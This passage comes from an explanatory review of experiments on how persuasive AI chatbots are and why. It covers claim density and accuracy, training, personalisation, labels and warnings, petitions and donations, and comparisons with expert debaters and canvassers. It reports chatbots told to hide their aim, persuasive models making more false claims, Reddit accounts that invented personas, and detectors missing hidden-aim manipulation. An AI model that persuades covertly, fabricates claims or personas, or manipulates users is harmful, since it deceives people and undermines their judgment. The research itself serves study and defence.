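| Gap in standard deviations of all answers | 0.07 SD |
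| Gap in standard deviations after allowing for earlier opinions | 0.27 SD |

The figure for Harris's lead is larger because it adds her gain to Trump's loss. The two SD figures follow from the published regression. Most people's answers were near one end of the scale or the other, so the SD of all answers was about 43 points. After adjusting for people's earlier opinions, the remaining SD is about 11 points, so the same 2.9-point shift is about four times as large when measured in SDs.

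Expressing a shift in SDs can thus make persuasion look weaker in a country simply because its citizens disagree more. If the SD were 20 points, the same 2.9-point shift would be 0.14 SD, twice the American figure.

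## What makes a chatbot more or less persuasive

Chatbots that argue the same case to similar people can differ widely in how much they change opinions. The largest body of evidence on why comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues varied a chatbot's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user. The chatbots that made the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive, but more of their claims were false. Having personal details about the user made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In later experiments, labelling a chatbot as AI did not make people harder to persuade, but warning them that chatbots can be instructed to persuade roughly halved the effect.

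### How the study separates possible causes

The study collected 76,977 responses, which the paper reports as participants, from 42,357 people in Britain, many of whom took part more than once. Each time, they talked with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The statements were balanced between left and right.

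Commercial models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took open-weight models of very different sizes and gave them all the same conversational training, which left size as the main difference. They measured size by the computing power used to build each model. To test the effect of extra training in persuasion, they compared versions of the same model with and without it.

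The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. Only some chatbots received information about the user. A separate group of participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation.

### What each change added

The table gives average effects in points on the 0–100 scale. The last column divides the gain by the starting effect.

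| Change | Effect without it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Conversation instead of a message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |

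According to the paper's summary, training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. These gains are relative, so if a chatbot moves average support by 8 points, a 51 percent gain brings the effect to about 12 points and a 27 percent gain brings it to about 10. The 51 percent maximum is well above the average gains from persuasion training in the table.

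Among the models with identical conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a much smaller model, moved it by 11.8. That version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o therefore had a larger effect than the 3.2 points that the researchers project from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not disclosed all of those changes, so it is unclear from the comparison which part of the training mattered.

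The researchers made chatbots more persuasive by having a second model predict which of several possible replies would change opinion most, then sending that reply. With this method, a small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without using a commercial model or accepting its safeguards. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

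*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. Training a small model on examples of persuasive text made its messages more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on people's judgments of which of two texts was more persuasive added nothing. But the study tested single messages on only 835 people, and its GPT-4 messages were no more persuasive than a neutral text, which is unusual. The two studies leave open which kind of training works best.

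Evidence on whether conversation makes a chatbot more persuasive is also mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that six-turn conversations with GPT-4 were not clearly more persuasive than a single message. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), one message tailored to a person's conspiracy belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. A chatbot can make more arguments in a longer conversation, so part of the advantage in the *Science* study may come from the extra content rather than from the exchange itself.

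About two fifths of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* study remained after a month. The researchers tested their persuasion training only in later experiments, so this follow-up didn't measure how long the gains from that training last. For their 2026 comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

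### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation its information density. For the *Science* study, they used GPT-4o to count the claims and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them. In samples, the counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, and the accuracy ratings at 0.84 with theirs.

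Strategies that led chatbots to make more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation across strategies was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight strategies. Across all conditions in the study, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and among commercial models it accounted for 75 percent.

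Several techniques from political psychology did worse than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judgment. Both may still work for human canvassers, whom people may find more empathetic.

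Overall, the checking model rated 81 percent of claims as accurate, meaning they scored above 50 out of 100. The share was lower when the chatbots were instructed to supply information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62 percent with that instruction and 78 percent with the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the instruction lowered it from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Accuracy fell each time, though the difference between the two GPT-4.5 experiments is a reason to treat the exact rates with caution.

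The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate:

22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims

5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

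A person talking to the more persuasive chatbot would hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

### Whether information causes the persuasion

The experimenters randomly assigned the instruction to use facts but did not directly control the number of claims. The instruction may also have changed the length, tone or confidence of the replies. The number of claims could therefore be correlated with persuasion without causing it.

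Costello and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and most of them discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. In the first experiment, the standard chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. A chatbot that had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments reduced it by 3.8 points. One told to inform people rather than persuade them did as well as the standard version.

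This is good evidence that factual argument causes much of the effect, at least for conspiracy beliefs. The test does not fully isolate the effect of facts, because the chatbot without them also told more stories and talked more about the harm such beliefs do. Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier experiment of this kind, arguing that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at the whole task.

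The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the sheer number of claims matters. A concise chatbot wrote half as many words as the standard version and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At the rate in the *Science* study, this should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points:

(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6

The estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. A few claims that answer a person's own reasons may account for most of the persuasion. Persuasion may also work differently for conspiracy beliefs than for political opinions, since the evidence against conspiracy beliefs is often more one-sided.

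Chen and colleagues gave their seven models the same instruction to use information and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. GPT-5 raised the share of people who supported the position it argued for by 20.4 percentage points when simply told to persuade, but by 11.0 when told to use information. GPT-4.1's effect also fell, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with the information instruction, but in the larger of the two experiments their gains were under one point and well within the margin of error.

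Recent models may already use plenty of facts without special instructions, so asking for more could crowd out other arguments. Chen and colleagues found that models appealed less to moral values when given the information instruction. They also found that people's opinions changed no more in conversations with more sources and numbers. Opinions changed most when the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing a petition. But a chatbot may suggest an action only after the person has started to agree, so this does not show that calls to action persuade people.

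The 2026 comparison with human persuaders supports the information account. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the AI lost its advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. However, 13 groups is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than the number of claims. Together, the experiments suggest that adding facts does increase persuasion, but not by a fixed amount per claim, and that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so.

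### Whether false claims persuade

If the most persuasive chatbots are also less accurate, falsehoods might make them effective. In one direct test in the *Science* study, researchers told a model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much falsehoods can increase persuasion.

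Other evidence also suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations containing a larger number of inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Inaccuracy could simply be a by-product of asking a model for many claims, because it may run out of solid evidence and start to use weaker material.

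False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had similar associations with changes in opinion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A persuader with enough true arguments may gain little from lying, but listeners are unlikely to penalise it for getting facts wrong.

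These are correlations, so they can't establish what makes a chatbot more persuasive. A stronger experiment would vary the number of claims and their accuracy separately, keeping the length and subject the same. Researchers would have to mislead some participants on purpose and correct the false claims afterwards.

### The dispute over personalisation

Some early results supported the fear that chatbots could persuade people by tailoring arguments to each person's age, politics or personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's psychological traits, in areas from consumer marketing to politics.

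In the best-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on a topic such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

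Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 percent gives 1.812, which converts back to a probability of:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

An 81.2 percent increase in the odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 64.4 percent. This is the source of the paper's other headline figure, the share of debates, leaving out ties, in which GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent. The increase in probability depends on the starting point. If the probability is 20 percent, the odds are 0.25, and raising them by 81.2 percent brings the probability to about 31 percent. In neither case does the number of people persuaded rise by 81.2 percent.

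The 81.2 percent figure compares personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personal information with the effect of using GPT-4. Testing personalisation directly means comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. After the correction, the odds were 48.7 percent higher with personal information, but the interval ran from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher, so the experiment can't establish that personalisation helped.

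Argyle and colleagues compared generic and personalised messages from GPT-4 in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. All their messages and conversations moved opinion, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but personalised messages did not clearly do better. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more. They would probably have missed a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the *Science* study. With the assumptions in the earlier sample-size example, detecting that gain would take about 27,000 people in each group:

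2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² × (1 − 0.8²) / 0.43² ≈ 27,000

Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, and the interval around their estimate is wide enough to include a very small benefit.

The designs also differed in ways that could matter. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, and in most conditions people moved further towards that side. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have helped more than in the *Science* study, where the chatbot had room for many arguments. That chatbot could use people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions nine further details, such as age and political party. No method of personalisation there added more than one point on average.

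These experiments measure only what a user profile adds, because a chatbot without one can still adapt to what the person writes. A small gain from the profile therefore doesn't show that adapting to the user has little effect. The experiments also used short questionnaires, and months of private conversations might reveal far more about what would persuade someone.

### Labels and distrust of the source

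Some laws require labels on AI-generated content to protect people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such labels make AI-written messages about four policies less persuasive. They told participants that the author was an AI model or a human expert, or gave no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, notes that the policies were not very polarising and that the data date from 2024.

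Earlier results were mixed, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a review by Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024). In one experiment in the review, people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Such ratings rarely track actual changes of opinion, so this finding can be right even if studies that measure opinion change find something different.

People might also discount a chatbot they believe to be politically biased. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested a related kind of suspicion by telling 403 Americans that the same chatbot came from either an American or a Chinese company. Before the conversation, participants trusted the intentions of the supposedly Chinese chatbot less, but it changed their opinions just as much. However, national origin is only a rough stand-in for political bias,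 and the conversations were about government surveillance and social media, not China.

General distrust of AI seems to offer a little protection against persuasion. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that the effect on conspiracy beliefs was 2.1 points smaller for each step down a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People with fairly low trust still changed their belief by more than 10 points. Trust was not randomly assigned, so people who distrust AI may be harder to persuade for other reasons.

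### Warnings about persuasion

Most users recognise a chatbot as AI without being told, and in one experiment labelling it made little difference to how persuasive it was. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in Britain discuss a policy with a chatbot that spoke for a campaign. Nearly everyone recognised it as AI, with or without a label. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. The results came out in July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI system.

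A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The effect in this group was 6.3 points. The researchers chose 60 issues on which earlier participants were easy to persuade, so the effects might be smaller on other issues. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign's methods, which gives campaigns a reason not to volunteer it.

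A general warning about chatbots can make them less persuasive, even if it reveals nothing about the particular chatbot being used. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1 percent (interval 36.8 to 59.5 percent). In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

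The average reduction was about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage from how far people moved between their first and second answers, because every participant talked to a persuasive chatbot. If some people with extreme opinions would have given more moderate answers the second time anyway, the true persuasive effect was smaller than the measured change, and the warning removed an even larger share of it. But some people may have reported less change because the warning made them reluctant to admit that a chatbot had influenced them.

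Warnings may do less to stop a chatbot from changing people's beliefs about facts. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their mind about a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not warn participants that the chatbot might be selective. Strong evidence may also persuade people even when they know someone is trying to convince them.

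In each of these experiments, people saw the warning or disclosure just before the conversation or throughout it. Users who see the same notice every day may stop paying attention to it. But a notice could work better in everyday use than in an experiment, because people who don't want a chatbot to persuade them can end the conversation.

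## From opinions to actions, and comparison with skilled human persuaders

Campaigns and charities usually need people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition, and a change of opinion on a questionnaire may not lead to any of these. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. Chatbots affected both, but the changes in opinion came mostly from people who did not yet support a petition, while the signatures came mostly from people who already did. In separate experiments, several of the same researchers compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and tested why the AI was more persuasive.

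### Petitions and donations

The petition experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026 and produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as the voting system, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. About 80 percent of participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted with an AI about a non-political subject such as recycling.

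Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To do so, they had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Signing is therefore firmer evidence than a stated intention, because it takes a little time and requires people to share personal details.

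In the first experiment, the share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than in the control group, and in the second it was 19.7 points higher. Effects on more demanding actions look smaller, although the units differ. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When they could earn money for it by clicking up to 100 times, they made only 2.3 more clicks, and that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

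The second experiment used newer models, two new petitions and several strategies designed to get people to act. One strategy, supplying information about the issue, appeared in both experiments, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2, so the new strategies can't explain the whole increase in signing.

Control participants never discussed the petition, so these effects combine the chatbot's persuasion with the effect of spending several minutes on the subject. A comparison group that read a leaflet would have shown how much the conversation added. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised trials and found that the chatbot's effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, but the trials varied too much for a firm ranking. All the petitions came from established charities and campaign groups, and a chatbot might collect far fewer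 signatures for a cause with few sympathisers.

### What a correlation across fifteen versions can show

The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive chatbot, one for each combination of five models and three kinds of instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated each version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these versions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment.

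These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they can help a campaign judge whether a version that changes opinions more will also collect more signatures. They do not show that people's opinions are unrelated to what they sign. Both correlations could be near zero even if every signature came from someone who supported the petition.

With so few versions to compare, the answer is uncertain. When a correlation is close to zero, its margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of points minus three:

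1.96 / √(15 − 3) ≈ 0.57

1.96 / √(8 − 3) ≈ 0.88

A more exact calculation gives intervals from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both intervals include a moderate correlation of 0.4, so the results rule out little beyond a very close link in the first experiment.

Noise in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. Each version in the first experiment had roughly 430 participants, which gives a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points for the share who signed. The real differences between versions may have been smaller than that. If all versions are about equally good at collecting signatures, there is hardly any variation in signing rates that opinion change could explain.

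The estimates of opinion change seem more reliable. Across the same 15 versions, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on their support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it.

Better evidence comes from the random assignment of instructions. In the first experiment, telling models to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the effects on signing were similar, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven strategies. About a thousand people talked to a chatbot using each strategy, so a gap of 4 points is somewhat larger than chance would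 usually produce.

Information still worked, as every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points. The strongest strategy, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). The strategies differed much more in their effect on support for the petition, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so a chatbot can collect many signatures while barely changing opinions.

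### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

The effect on opinions can differ from the effect on signatures because the two occur mainly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The researchers had not planned this analysis for the first experiment, but the result fits a distinction that political scientists have long drawn between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

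For example, suppose 50 people support a petition at 6 on a seven-point scale and 50 oppose it at 2. One chatbot presents facts and moves every opponent from 2 to 3. Average support rises by half a point, but nobody signs, because a person at 3 is still against the petition. Another chatbot gets 20 of the supporters to sign without changing anyone's opinion. The first chatbot would rank higher in an opinion survey, even though the petition's organisers would prefer the second.

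Supporters at the top of the scale have little room to move up, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that this limit did not account for the difference.

Chatbots can affect an election by changing whom people vote for or whether they vote. In a race between two candidates, a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, and a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one. Campaigns may still gain more from mobilising supporters if they are much easier to influence. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss the effect on turnout and could lead a campaign or a regulator to worry about the wrong version of a chatbot.

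### Finding people who might beat a chatbot

A large effect doesn't show that a chatbot does better than a person would have done in its place. Early comparisons mostly used ordinary people as the human side. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for example, the model's rivals were other online participants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and humans, and results varied with the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation or a single message. It pooled only seven studies, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

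Human persuaders may also do badly because they have little reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to steer quiz-takers towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both directions. However, its influence weakened over repeated interactions while the humans' did not, so measuring a single conversation may overstate a chatbot's advantage.

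Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much more skilled human persuaders for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, since retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI to rely on information, the strategy that had changed opinions most in earlier work.

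The researchers first recruited 132 ordinary people from an online panel. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 people competed to change the minds of a separate group. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on the ten policies, choosing those they expected to argue most persuasively. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

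The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
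| Canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The bonus for each conversation depended on how well the person did relative to the AI. The four best persuaders in each skilled group also won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the top tenth of the ordinary people received £10.

Skill and preparation helped, but the debaters were not reliably better than the tournament winners, as the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who had disagreed with the policy beforehand.

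An exceptional individual might beat the AI even if the group does not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the best score was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. But most people held fewer than 25 conversations, so they adjusted each person's score towards the group average. Without that adjustment, a few people scored significantly above the AI, though fewer than would be expected by chance.

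Dropout could have distorted the comparison, because in the first two experiments fewer people left conversations with AI than conversations with humans. The researchers recalculated AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, and the lead remained above zero.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion. The tool could also show them what the AI would have written at any point in a past conversation.

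After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable claims. That increase was only from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, while the AI made about 37. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have helped. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The coaching gave the debaters their first feedback on how persuasive they had been. Eight hours may be too short to change habits formed over an average of nine years of competition.

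In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers then tested a restricted version of the AI that averaged about 51 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

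This is good evidence that the lead over experts came from how much the AI could write in the time available. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how well it had understood them. The restriction changed length and speed together, though, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

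The number of claims doesn't fully explain the tie. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their points better, or each extra claim may add less than the one before. An instruction to rely on information may also suit long messages, and the AI might have done better in short ones with a different strategy.

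Even at human speed, the AI had an effect of close to 10 points, about twice that of ordinary people in the first experiment. A campaign that uses AI to send text messages has no reason to slow it down, so its advantage applies wherever people argue in writing and read what they receive.

### Canvassers and real donations

Canvassers, who make a living by getting strangers to agree to something, were slightly worse at changing opinions than debaters, who train to win arguments before judges. But the canvassers had no paid research time and did not choose the policies, so the difference is weak evidence of which profession is more persuasive.

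In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK had a more familiar task. They tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in the petition research.

In the results released in June 2026, people who had talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. This is the basis for the claim that AI was nearly three times as effective:

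17.2 / 6.4 ≈ 2.7

The ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' is much less certain than the difference between them. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the AI might have been many times as effective, or less than twice as effective. The difference is 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so it is clearly above zero. The AI got more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

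Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about larger ones. The firm's own record supports this objection, since it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, while participants in the experiment were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the stakes were low and that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or regular donations. In September 2026, typically four and a half months after the conversation, they gave participants another £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

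### Whether the lead would survive outside paid text chats

Typing put the human persuaders at a disadvantage that they would not have in speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, a person could say far more in the same 95 seconds:

150 × 95 / 60 ≈ 240 words

An AI speaking at that speed would need almost two minutes to deliver its average reply of 294 words. If the quantity of information explains its lead in text, much of that lead should disappear in spoken conversation. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes live political calls with 4,300 American adults, in which male- and female-sounding AI callers were about equally persuasive. Comparing AI with experienced human callers would better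 test whether it keeps its lead.

Canvassers also normally work face to face, where they can read expressions and build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that other experiments found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations. In their own donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These findings make it less likely that rapport would make up for the canvassers' disadvantage. The objection about speed remains, because an AI that has to speak loses its speed advantage over a fast talker whether or not rapport matters.

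The chat software slowed the human persuaders further. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, as someone working from a script normally could. Hackenburg and colleagues say they disabled pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and accept that such restrictions may have held people back. They also acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. AI's lead over strangers, they add, may not extend to friends or doctors whom the listener already trusts.

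Payment matters because the AI's advantage depends on people reading long messages. Participants earned about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, although they could leave after two exchanges. An unpaid person might give up on a 294-word reply but answer a short one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

One test involved people who were not paid to take part. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum, where the accounts did better at changing people's minds than about 98 percent of human users. But people on that forum have asked for counterarguments, and some of the accounts invented personal histories, including one that posed as a rape victim. Those lies could have contributed as much to the result as the quality of the arguments. Linch considers the deception unethical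 but thinks it makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for manipulation will lie too.

Cost also matters to campaigns. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI therefore saves between a quarter and a half, much less than the near-zero cost of generating the messages might suggest.

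## Tests that replace people with simulated ones

Experiments with real participants are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, and some would be unethical. For example, researchers can't try to recruit volunteers to a terrorist group to find out how persuasive a chatbot is. Researchers therefore often use language models in place of people. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis, required more than 135,000 persuasion attempts per model, far more than the 76,977 responses in the *Science* study. Its other reasons for simulating people are that the test can be repeated and exposes nobody to propaganda.

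In the simplest tests, a model reads arguments and judges which are persuasive. In others, a model plays the person whose mind the chatbot is trying to change. Researchers also simulate many people talking to one another and track opinion across the group. All of these tests depend on models responding to arguments as people do, and so far the evidence for that is weak.

### Models as judges of arguments

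A model can check a claim by comparing it with a source, but to judge persuasiveness it has to predict how a person will react. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether models can do this using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models then played the role of the poster and judged each reply separately.

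The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18, and the lowest kappa of any model was 0.08. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging several of them would not remove the error. They gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people responded better to new points. However, it is hard to predict how one stranger will react, and the study did not test how well other people could do it. Some posters may also never have read the replies that were counted as failures.

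Automated detectors of manipulation also predict its effects poorly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting a paid product. The researchers applied four published detection methods to the transcripts. The best score had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the change in belief, and the other correlations were close to zero.

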